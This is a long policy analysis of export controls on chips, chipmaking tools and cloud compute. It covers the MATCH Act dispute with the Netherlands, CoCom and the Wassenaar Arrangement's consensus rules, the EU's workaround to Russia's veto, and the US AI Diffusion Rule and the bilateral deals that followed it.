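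The change of trigger works in the opposite direction. Under the Senate bill, the extension of controls starts only if the administration finds that delay is harmful, so an administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands could put off making that finding. Under the House amendment, the Commerce Department must act unless officials can certify that the allies have complied, so hesitating would not stop the extension. The present administration has been reluctant to tighten chip controls, so this difference could matter more than the extra 90 days.

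The U.S. House of Representatives amendment would also require officials to reimpose American controls if an ally weakened its own "through licensing administration policies or practices". The Netherlands could therefore fall out of compliance by approving too many licence applications, even if its rules stayed the same. When the controls applied to a country, the Bureau would write to the chief executives of that country's toolmakers to explain the law and the penalties. One suggested way to impose the controls is to remove allies' current licence exemptions, presumably including the one of December 2024.

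The amendment is milder on servicing. It would require firms to get a licence to maintain machines in listed factories, but its main clauses do not require officials to refuse one. A later clause on annual reports could mean that officials should refuse, so ASML could not be sure which reading would prevail. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an earlier House revision, in mid-April, had already eased the pressure on ASML's maintenance contracts.

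Since June the bill has moved mainly through the Senate. In July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills on chip sales. By late August all three were in the Senate's version, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep them in the final one, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that Bloomberg expected the final package within days. Press accounts from late November and early December still describe a 150-day deadline,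 which suggests that negotiators were working from the Senate's timetable.

### The sponsors' case

Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill aims to stop adversaries from buying chokepoint tools they cannot build themselves, whether from America or its partners. Supporters also repeat the complaint that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their allied rivals, and the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) adds that Chinese buyers use front companies to get round restrictions on named companies. A countrywide ban would make front companies useless. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also supports the bill as a way to close gaps that threaten the American lead in compute.

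The complaint about fairness is accurate. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk, and American firms gave up this business in China on the assumption that US allies would follow. Washington could also end the disparity by letting American firms service the same machines, but the sponsors reject this because they want the machines to stop working. Their case therefore depends on whether withdrawing allied tools and engineers would hold China back.

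Some experts think that advanced Chinese factories could not keep their machines running for more than a year without outside servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this because the engineers who maintain these machines for ASML and Tokyo Electron are mostly Chinese, many of them employed by subcontractors, and would stay in China and find new employers. Parts are a harder problem because the laser in a DUV machine wears out and the main suppliers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, although a Beijing company, RSLaser, might replace them. Chinese firms already make etching and deposition tools close to the standard that advanced chips need, but they have nothing comparable in lithography.

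This suggests that the bill's effect would be uneven. Banning Tokyo Electron's etching machines might mainly win customers for Chinese toolmakers, while banning ASML's immersion machines could hold China back for years. The sponsors' argument is strongest for the machines made by ASML, a Dutch company, so the Netherlands would bear much of the burden of making the policy work.

### The Dutch and European case

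The Dutch government accepted in Sjoerdsma's written answers in May that uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology are a security concern, but it objects to who decides on controls. It holds that each country is responsible for its own export law. It calls its approach "surgical", meaning that officials act on specific risks rather than against a whole country.

The Dutch government hardened its tone when the bill was added to the defence package. On 18 November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands opposes "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect", according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). China has its own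 reasons to welcome the dispute, and its state news agency, Xinhua, covered it closely. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament the first priority was to get the bill out of the defence package, because its inclusion made adoption much more likely.

The second Dutch argument concerns ASML's income. Hoogeveen's question in April put China at 33% of the company's revenue in 2025 and cited ASML's expectation that the share would fall to about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. JPMorgan estimates that it would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia (2026). If China still accounted for a fifth of sales by then, ASML would lose about half of its Chinese business.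 The loss would be serious but survivable, and ASML already expects a steeper fall in the Chinese share this year without any new American law.

The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes a letter from Dutch MPs warning that Washington risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect. This argument might persuade American legislators because it appeals to their own goals. It is plausible, since lost sales leave toolmakers less money for research, and a country that cannot buy tools has more reason to build them. The argument is stronger for etching tools, where Chinese firms are close to replacing foreign suppliers, than for lithography. China has pushed its domestic toolmakers for years under the milder controls, so it's hard to tell how much a stricter rule would add to that push.

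Dutch officials also have to consider Chinese retaliation, which would fall on the Netherlands, a much smaller trading partner than the United States. In July, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The Netherlands has sought support from the EU. On 27 November, ten MPs submitted a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions, and Sjoerdsma planned to raise the matter with EU trade ministers the following Monday. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has since objected that allies should settle export controls by consultation, not imposition, SunMedia reports. It adds that the White House responded to European complaints by describing the bill as an initiative of Congress. This leaves the Dutch with no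 negotiating partner able to make an offer, since the administration disclaims the bill and Congress does not conduct diplomacy. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington in the week of 7 December for a last attempt to stop the bill, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

Japan and South Korea have not campaigned publicly as the Dutch have, although both have a lot at stake. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same demands as ASML, and Tokyo Electron earns money from the servicing that Congress wants to end. South Korea's interests are more mixed. Its toolmakers already lack the December 2024 exemption, so they have less to lose. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, and both versions of the bill exempt such existing factories from the countrywide ban. The two companies could even gain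 if they lost Chinese competitors and kept their own Chinese factories supplied. This makes it less likely that the toolmaking countries will oppose the bill together.

### Whether the allies decide or comply

The record since 2022 offers some support for the argument that the allies have real leverage. Washington waited most of a year for the Dutch and Japanese rules instead of imposing its own. When it extended its own rules abroad in December 2024, it exempted both countries. Dutch and Japanese firms still service machines in advanced Chinese factories, four years after American firms had to stop. The House amendment's longer deadline, consultation with allies and expiry date might also be responses to allied pressure, although American firms and cautious legislators also had reasons to want some of these changes.

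The allies have this leverage because the United States needs what they hold. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material before EUV exposure and develop them afterward. TSMC, Samsung and Intel depend on both firms. Japan and the Netherlands could hardly make a credible threat to cut off these customers, so cooperating slowly is a more usable form of leverage. Washington wants allied officials to check where machines go and share what they learn, and a government that feels coerced can do this badly without openly refusing.

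European governments have openly defied Washington before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk considers the comparison weak because the pipeline order came with little consultation, while talks on tools have lasted for years. It also argues that European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the tool ban threatens only the interests of a few firms. Sjoerdsma, however, told parliament that opposition to the ban was a matter of national interest.

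A better reason for doubt is that the company would now risk much more by defying the United States. The EU has a blocking statute, which forbids European firms to obey certain foreign laws. In 2018 the EU applied it to the restored American sanctions on Iran, but large European firms left Iran anyway because they valued their American business more. ASML would face the same choice, and it has stronger ties to the United States, where it has important customers and makes its light sources.

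The allies have succeeded in changing when a control arrives, how the law words it and which office issues the licence, but much less often what the control covers. The older immersion machines are the clearest case. The Dutch left them uncontrolled in 2023, Washington claimed control over them within weeks, and a year later the Dutch adopted the American position to handle the licences themselves. Individual licences have followed a similar pattern. At the start of 2024, ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for shipments to China, after reports of American pressure. Servicing, a central target of the MATCH Act, is the main exception, and there the allies have held out on what the controls cover.

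The Dutch government probably agreed with the controls on EUV machines, and perhaps with those on the better immersion machines. It has its own intelligence on Chinese military use and its own interest in keeping ASML ahead, and a decision isn't imposed merely because an ally reached it first. But agreement doesn't explain the later steps well, because the Dutch could have listed the older models in 2023 but waited until US law already covered them.

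The arrangement gives the allies some discretion. A Dutch official can approve an application and answer to the Dutch parliament for it, which doesn't happen when the Bureau decides. The Dutch used that discretion to keep selling to Chinese makers of ordinary chips. Chinese buyers of older machines have had better access under three licensing offices that decide differently than they would have had under a single American rule. The MATCH Act would remove most of this benefit, because approving such a sale could trigger American controls on the whole of the Netherlands.

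The bill also gives allies no remedy if the United States weakens its controls, although it requires the United States to reimpose its controls on an ally that weakens its own. The House amendment forbids officials to grant an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, but it does not similarly protect ASML or Tokyo Electron. The United States has already loosened its own controls by withdrawing the January 2025 chip framework and later allowing H200 sales, and it did not need Dutch or Japanese consent for either decision.

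A few changes would bring the bill closer to shared control while keeping its deadline. The House amendment already requires officials to consult allies when they draw up the list of tools, which is when a Dutch or Japanese engineer could most usefully argue that a particular machine does not matter. Congress could require the departments to answer those objections in writing and to publish the list along with the reasons. It could also let an ally suspend its own controls if Washington licensed an American competitor to sell the same tool. The United States could still act alone, but it would have to follow the same rules it asks its allies to follow.

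## Export control regimes that decide by consensus

The Netherlands, Japan and the United States aligned their rules on chipmaking tools without setting up a common body. Supplier states also have older bodies that decide by consensus, so any single member can block a decision. Two of these, CoCom and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, have dealt with computers and chipmaking tools. The Western allies ran their Cold War embargo on the communist states through CoCom. One member's objection could stop another member's export in CoCom, but in Wassenaar it can only keep an item off the common list.

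### The CoCom veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began in 1949 as a gentlemen's understanding among allies, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. It was not based on a treaty. By its last years it had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. About 30 people staffed its secretariat in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and other weapons risks.

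The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. A government whose firm wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the committee for an exception, and every other member had to approve. These requests regularly involved computers. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter, the US Office of Technology Assessment counted the approved computer sales in a separate table.

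Changes to the list and exceptions to it both required unanimity. Any one member could therefore keep a new item off the list, or keep a listed item on it and block every other member's sales of it. Luxembourg formally had as much power to stop a French computer sale as the United States did, but the United States was the member that most often vetoed exports, and it frequently enforced its own controls as well.

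None of this was binding in international law. According to a declassified CIA paper from the 1980s, the unanimity rule made the committee more effective when members agreed on what to control, but let any one of them obstruct it when their security and trade interests diverged. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions, according to the US National Academies. It could have vetoed each request for an exception on its own, but a member that was repeatedly refused might have stopped submitting requests, and the committee could not have punished it.

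In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case of the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could cut the complex curves of a quiet submarine propeller. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. Other CoCom members would surely have vetoed the sale, but they had no chance to because Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985, but the Japanese government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial.

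The affair became public in 1987. The new propellers had made Soviet submarines harder for the US Navy to track, and lawmakers called for a ban on imports from both companies. On 1 July nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, according to *The Return of Export Controls*. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years.

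Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, treated the case as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings. Members could veto exports that another government wanted to approve, but the veto was no help when a government failed to check what its firms were selling. Congress imposed the sanctions that followed, and they worked because both firms wanted American customers. In January 1988 the members responded by tightening enforcement and shortening the list, according to a news report, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. They dropped controls on some less sophisticated computers. Washington had already indicated that it would let the Soviets buy most computers in the class of the IBM PC XT. A shorter list leaves officials more time for each item, and it gave the Europeans and Japanese something in return for stricter enforcement.

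### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

CoCom lost its purpose with the end of the Soviet Union. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology, and the members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994. In 1996, 33 states, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Because the new body could hardly aim its list at Moscow, its members undertook to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and dual-use technology wherever they might occur. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau describe this as a move away from targeting a group of adversaries. The members later added the aim of keeping these items from terrorists. The body now has 42 member states on six continents. India, the most recent, joined in 2017. Taiwan, despite its chip foundries, is not a member.

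Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods. The lists are politically but not legally binding, and each state writes them into its own law and issues its own licences. If Germany licenses a listed machine for a buyer in Brazil, no other member can stop the sale. Members tell each other about licences they refuse and sometimes about those they grant. NTI expected controls to vary more between members than they had under CoCom, because each state makes its own licensing decisions.

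To add an item to the list, a member proposes an entry, and technical specialists from the member governments discuss its wording and thresholds in the Experts Group. A separate working group deals with policy. The Plenary, in which every member state has a seat, then accepts or rejects the entry at its regular annual meeting, usually in December. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

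The entry then has no effect until governments change their laws, which took the EU 351 days in its latest update. The Plenary made its decisions on 3 and 4 December 2025. EU officials discussed drafts in January and April 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), and the European Commission adopted the update on 14 September. The European Parliament and the member governments then had two months to object. The regulation took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a notice for exporters. An entry that had needed three years in Vienna would have taken almost four to reach European law, while Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year.

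### The arithmetic of unanimity

Even if each of the 42 members independently had a 98% chance of agreeing to a proposal, the chance that all 42 would agree is only 0.98⁴², or about 43%, so most proposals would fail.

The result depends heavily on the number of members:

| Chance that each state agrees | 17 states (CoCom) | 27 states (EU) | 42 states (Wassenaar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42% | 25% | 12% |
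| 98% | 71% | 58% | 43% |
| 99% | 84% | 76% | 66% |

For a proposal to have a 90% chance of passing by consensus among 42 states, each state would have to object to no more than about one proposal in 400. Loosening the rule slightly would help much more than winning over individual governments. If each state agrees with probability 0.98, a proposal passes 79% of the time when one objection is not enough to block it, and 95% of the time when two are not enough.

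Governments do not really decide independently, so consensus is more likely than these figures imply. If all 42 always thought alike, the chance would be 98%. Members also talk for months before the Plenary and change a text until the objectors give way. A state does not need to be enthusiastic either, because consensus only requires that nobody objects. An uncontroversial technical entry probably has a much better than 43% chance of being adopted, which fits the members' record of amending their lists almost every year.

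A member that objects on principle has a much larger effect. If 41 states each agree with probability 0.98 and a 42nd always refuses, removing the 42nd raises the chance of agreement from zero to 44%. If Russia were as likely to agree as the others, removing it would raise the chance only from 43% to 44%. The case for going on without Russia therefore depends entirely on how Russia has used its vote.

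### Russia's veto

Since invading Ukraine, another member, in February 2022, Russia has blocked major additions to the list. According to Brockmann and Héau, it reportedly stopped American proposals on certain quantum technologies. In 2023 the Netherlands planned to propose adding its new national controls on chipmaking tools, but the Dutch trade minister said in advance that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block them. The entries that matter most for compute were therefore among the least likely to be added.

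The other members cannot expel Russia. CSIS explains that the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and that any decision to remove a member would need the agreement of all 42, including Russia. Russia has no reason to leave, because membership gives it status and lets it veto proposals that could harm its interests. Trying to force it out could also alienate other members, so "Wassenaar minus one", as officials call the idea of carrying on without Russia, might mean losing several members instead of one.

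Russia's veto can keep new technology off the control lists, but it cannot remove controls agreed before 2022, because deleting an entry also takes consensus. When the pandemic cancelled the 2020 meetings, the 2019 lists stayed in force.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's Plenary of December 2025 fits this pattern. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), by the Japanese ambassador Kaifu Atsushi, lists updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. Members also deleted certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer have military significance. The statement mentions no change on chips, chipmaking tools or quantum computers. South Korea took over as chair of the Plenary for 2026 and the Netherlands kept the chair of the Experts Group, so two states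 with chokepoints in the chip supply chain now lead the discussions. The next Plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, and no result was public by 5 December.

The United States has also become less active in the regime. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back staff contact with foreign governments, according to a June 2026 paper from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, who wrote the paper, call the United States a leading member "until recently". An absent government does not block decisions, but the other members lose the technical knowledge of the country that designs most AI chips, and the member best placed to trade concessions for votes.

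### Controls without consensus

Since 2024, willing states have increasingly adopted the blocked controls in parallel, without waiting for all 42 members to agree. These are called plurilateral controls. CSIS counted eleven states that tightened their national rules between February and October 2024, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Most of these changes covered quantum computing, advanced chips or the tools to make them.

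The United States linked these national lists with a licence exception. On 6 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to export newly listed items to all destinations, but exempted exports to countries that had put equivalent technical controls on the same items. It judged equivalence item by item. According to CSIS, Japan, Australia and nine European countries could receive at least some of 24 technologies this way. South Korea was not among them. The Bureau can change its list of eligible countries quickly. *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) records that it added Japan, along with Denmark and Finland, for the appropriate items on 17 September, nine days after Japan's new controls took effect.

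This is much faster than Wassenaar, but one government decides whose controls count as equivalent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the controls came out of extensive discussions with international partners, so the others had some influence on the content. They have no vote on which countries the table lists, however, and the Bureau could remove a country as easily as it added Japan. The exception is still fairer than a threat, because a state that adopts the controls gets easier access to American goods, while a state that declines keeps its own law and applies for licences. The MATCH Act would impose American rules on the exports of an ally that declined. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that the EU told Washington on 30 November 2026 not to do this.

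Exporters in all 27 EU member states follow a common control list, but more than half of the governments have additional controls of their own. Because goods move freely inside the single market, a firm could send a machine from a country that controls it to one that doesn't, and export it from there. The Commission could not close this gap on its own authority, because the member states, not the EU, belong to Wassenaar. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) explains that, apart from cybersurveillance tools, the Commission may add to the common list only items that reflect commitments the states have accepted in the international regimes. If Russia blocked an entry, the Commission had no decision to copy into the common list.

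The governments found a way round this in May 2025, when all 27 told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) treats these as commitments in the sense of the law, although the items were not on Wassenaar's list, and attributes the lack of agreement there to Russia's behaviour. This is a generous reading of the law, since Cyprus, one of the 27, does not belong to the Arrangement. The additions took effect on 15 November 2025 and covered quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing chips. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*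 (2025), the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion.

The Commission did the same again in 2026, when its second update added equipment for EUV lithography, for inspecting the masks that carry a chip's pattern and for cleaning single wafers, along with more advanced computing chips. It numbers such items in a separate "500 series", which marks controls that the international regimes have not agreed on, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Exporters and foreign governments can therefore see which controls 42 states have agreed on and which are the EU's alone.

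The EU has replaced a consensus of 42 governments with one of 27, since the Commission's argument rested on acceptance by all EU members. By the arithmetic above, that raises the chance of agreement from 43% to 58%, but removing Russia, a determined opponent, matters far more. German and Finnish industry groups had complained about the delays at Wassenaar, and the German machine builders' association, the VDMA, asked the members to implement the blocked proposals whatever Russia did. Exporters seem to mind a patchwork of national rules more than having their goods on a common list.

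CSIS also considers a new regime but doubts it is practical. Many countries write the Wassenaar lists into their own law and would have to replace them. European governments fear that Washington would use a smaller group to target China openly. Proposals for an alternative have come mainly from the United States since 2022, and none has gained much support.

### Whether neutral lists earn acceptance

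Bromley and Maletta, writing for SIPRI, defend the older regimes on grounds of legitimacy. The agreed lists name no country, and members base them on two aims that most states share, preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and preventing dangerous build-ups of arms. A state that cannot buy a listed item can at least accept that the same rule applies to everyone. Controls that target one country, or serve only the supplier's strategic interest, weaken this acceptance. Bromley and Maletta think such controls damage both the regimes and the standing of export controls in general.

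SIPRI describes several ways this happens. The United States has used its controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. China has suddenly imposed controls on critical minerals, and sometimes quickly withdrawn them, without a clear technical reason. Other governments then find it harder to believe that any control is about security, and they copy the practice. SIPRI adds that China's controls also go far beyond the regimes' lists.

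The history of membership offers some support for this view. India and Mexico once distrusted the regimes as a way to withhold advanced technology but later asked to join. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members. In *General Debate Statement* (2026), György Molnár, who heads the Wassenaar secretariat, calls the lists a global standard and "a public good" and reports regular talks with 45 countries outside the Arrangement. So many governments would probably not have copied a list meant to deny goods to China.

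But states may copy the lists without thinking them fair, because doing so makes it easier to buy American and European technology. In 2023, despite the lists' neutral wording, China and several developing countries complained at the United Nations that the regimes restrict exports for peaceful purposes to developing states. They were objecting to the effect of the lists, which no change of wording would alter. Members also apply neutral lists selectively. To join Wassenaar, a state must have a policy of not selling arms or sensitive goods to countries whose behaviour is a cause for concern, and each government decides for itself which countries these are.

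The Dutch rule on chipmaking tools is a useful test of neutral wording because it names no country. The government published it on 30 June 2023, and on 3 July China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. China may also have been responding to the American controls, but the neutral wording evidently did not keep the Netherlands out of a dispute in which Beijing saw itself as the target. Neutral wording probably matters less to the country most affected by the controls than to the many states that are watching.

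CoCom openly targeted one bloc and still lasted 44 years, which makes it a harder case for SIPRI's argument for neutral rules. Its members accepted it because they shared an enemy, and it did not need Soviet acceptance. A group with a common enemy can evidently do without neutral rules as long as the enemy remains. But the suppliers of AI chips are less united about China than CoCom's members were about the Soviet Union, and they also want countries such as India and Brazil to stop resale to China. Those countries have no reason to help with an embargo that is not theirs, so SIPRI's argument is stronger for chips than it would have been in 1960.

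Critics of the regimes argue that a neutral list protects nobody if a hostile member can veto changes to it. Russia is at war with another member and can block joint controls on new technologies, so its army can buy the goods while the other members wait for its agreement. The objection is strong but overstated, because the entries from before 2022 still apply. SIPRI points out that even the failed proposals had some use, because national governments and the EU adopted controls on quantum computers, chips and 3D printing that the members had discussed in Vienna. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from its 2026 yearbook, reports that the Russian veto led a growing number of states to adopt controls in this way.

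However, the critics' objection applies to the consensus rule, not to neutral lists. The EU's 500 series names no country and applies to every destination outside the EU, and Russia had no say in it. The American rule of September 2024 also required licences worldwide and, at least formally, exempted states based on their conduct. The American rules of October 2022, by contrast, name China. A supplier can therefore avoid the veto and keep the neutrality that SIPRI values.

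Going around the Russian veto does give up the agreement of a wide group. India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa have a vote on the Wassenaar list and none on the EU's. If Singapore and Israel now copy the 500 series as they copied the older entries, they probably cared about neutral wording and technical quality. If they don't, the breadth of the agreement mattered, and the states that go around the veto are losing broad agreement that they cannot easily rebuild.

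### China's application

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear exports, in the 2000s. It also applied to the other three regimes, including Wassenaar, but its applications stalled. According to SIPRI, the members were still concerned about Chinese exports that could help others build weapons, and China gradually lost interest. Wassenaar's members reviewed the pending applications again in December 2025 and announced no new member.

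SIPRI suggests that the members should reconsider China's applications. It grants that this would be very hard at present, but hopes that even small steps might encourage China to drop national controls that go beyond the agreed lists. China has given some sign of interest. In a white paper at the end of 2025, its government stressed its part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the other regimes.

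The obvious objection to admitting China is that it could veto any new entry on chips. That would change little while Russia blocks such entries anyway, but if Russia became cooperative again, China could still block them, and members would face the same problem that made them look for ways around Russia. Membership would also let China see which licences the others had refused. A government that suspects Chinese buyers of using front companies would not want to tell Beijing which ones it had caught.

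The benefits are also uncertain, because Wassenaar's commitments are political and each state may control items beyond the list. China could join and keep its restrictions on minerals, just as the United States has kept its restrictions on chips. The record of existing members is mixed. India went from sceptic to chair of the 2023 Plenary, but Russia has been a member from the beginning and membership did not restrain it. Every member would have to consent to China's admission, and the United States is unlikely to do so.

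The members could offer China a smaller step without a vote. The Arrangement already briefs outsiders on changes to its lists, and in 2008 it held separate talks with China as part of this outreach. Such talks could let Chinese officials question the technical grounds for a control and get an answer. But the controls that China most wants to question are now in American, Dutch and Japanese rules and in the EU's 500 series, so a briefing in Vienna would not reach the officials who wrote them. The Commission and the Bureau of Industry and Security could hold such meetings themselves without Russia's permission.

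## Conditions on cloud and data-centre access

Controls on chips and chipmaking tools apply when goods cross a border, but a company can get compute without importing anything by renting a cloud provider's chips in another country and using them over the internet. Governments can control this access by setting conditions for cloud providers or for the companies that sell them chips. So far, most of these conditions have come from the United States.

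### Why rented compute is easier to cut off

A cloud provider can cut off rented compute within minutes by closing the customer's account, leaving the customer with only the data it has copied elsewhere. A lithography machine, by contrast, keeps working after the government that licensed it withdraws approval, at least until it needs new parts.

A cloud provider also knows more about its customers than a toolmaker does. It sees who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and it sees this every day, while a licensing officer learns about a buyer mainly from the application. Providers do not usually see what a customer computes, but thousands of linked chips running for weeks suggest the training of a large model.

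A data centre's location matters less than its owner's nationality. The five American companies that hold most of the world's AI compute run data centres on several continents, and US law applies to these companies wherever they operate. Brazil can inspect, tax or close an American company's data centre in São Paulo, but it cannot easily make the company serve a customer whom the US government has told it to drop.

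Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close this gap. The bill had not become law by mid-November. American officials have instead controlled foreign clouds through the chips inside them.

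### The main kinds of condition

When a foreign data centre needs a licence for its chips, officials can attach terms to the licence. In October 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security created a standing version of this arrangement, the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which lets an approved data centre abroad receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. The Bureau reserves it for "trusted end users" who meet certain prerequisites, and the host country must assure the US government that the technology will be safe there, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

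Other conditions concern data centres' customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told American cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks do, so that officials could find out whether foreigners were training AI models in US data centres. According to *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), France's AI Commission complained that the order's provisions would help reinforce American dominance by slowing foreign development.

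President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his administration has used the same idea. A January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China but requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. It also limits a seller's shipments of each chip to China to half the volume it ships to American users.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

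In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to allocate AI compute worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for some countries. It also put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run a copy of the model.

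The 18 exempt countries included Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The middle tier, which faced caps, included India, Brazil, Israel and Switzerland, as well as Poland, Austria and several other EU members.

The rule measured the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. For the middle tier, the main limits were:

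- Each country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security could double this to about 100,000.
- Purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP per company per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence and did not count towards the country's cap.
- A company based in the middle tier that met American security standards could obtain a separate allocation, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.
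- A large cloud provider from an exempt country could get one authorisation to build anywhere in the middle tier, but could put no more than 7% of its compute in any one of these countries and no more than 25% in all of them. American providers also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

A country's basic three-year cap was a quarter of the number of chips that xAI already had at a single site, Colossus. The cap was the same for every country, so Malta, with about half a million people, could import as much as India, with 1.4 billion. A provider with a million H100s could place 70,000 of them in one middle-tier country, more than that country's basic cap. The rule therefore gave governments that wanted more compute a reason to invite in American cloud companies rather than help local ones buy chips.

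The case for the caps was that smugglers were moving chips into China, and a cap stops a small country from importing far more than it could plausibly use. The caps also kept most of the largest data centres in the United States and countries it trusted.

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement that the rule restricted some EU members and not others, although they share a single market. Poland's government protested too. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft warned that it would push partners such as India and Switzerland towards Chinese suppliers. The companies had an obvious commercial motive to object, but the warning about Chinese suppliers mattered to Washington regardless.

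The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. It said the rule stifled American innovation and would harm relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and allies. These evidently had some influence, but no foreign government had a formal say in the rule's adoption or withdrawal. The Bureau did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

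### What replaced it

The administration first dealt with countries one at a time. In May 2025 it agreed an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it would build at home. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting terms. Such deals can give a host government more than a cap would, but only if it has something to offer, and Kenya could not make the same promise as the Emirates.

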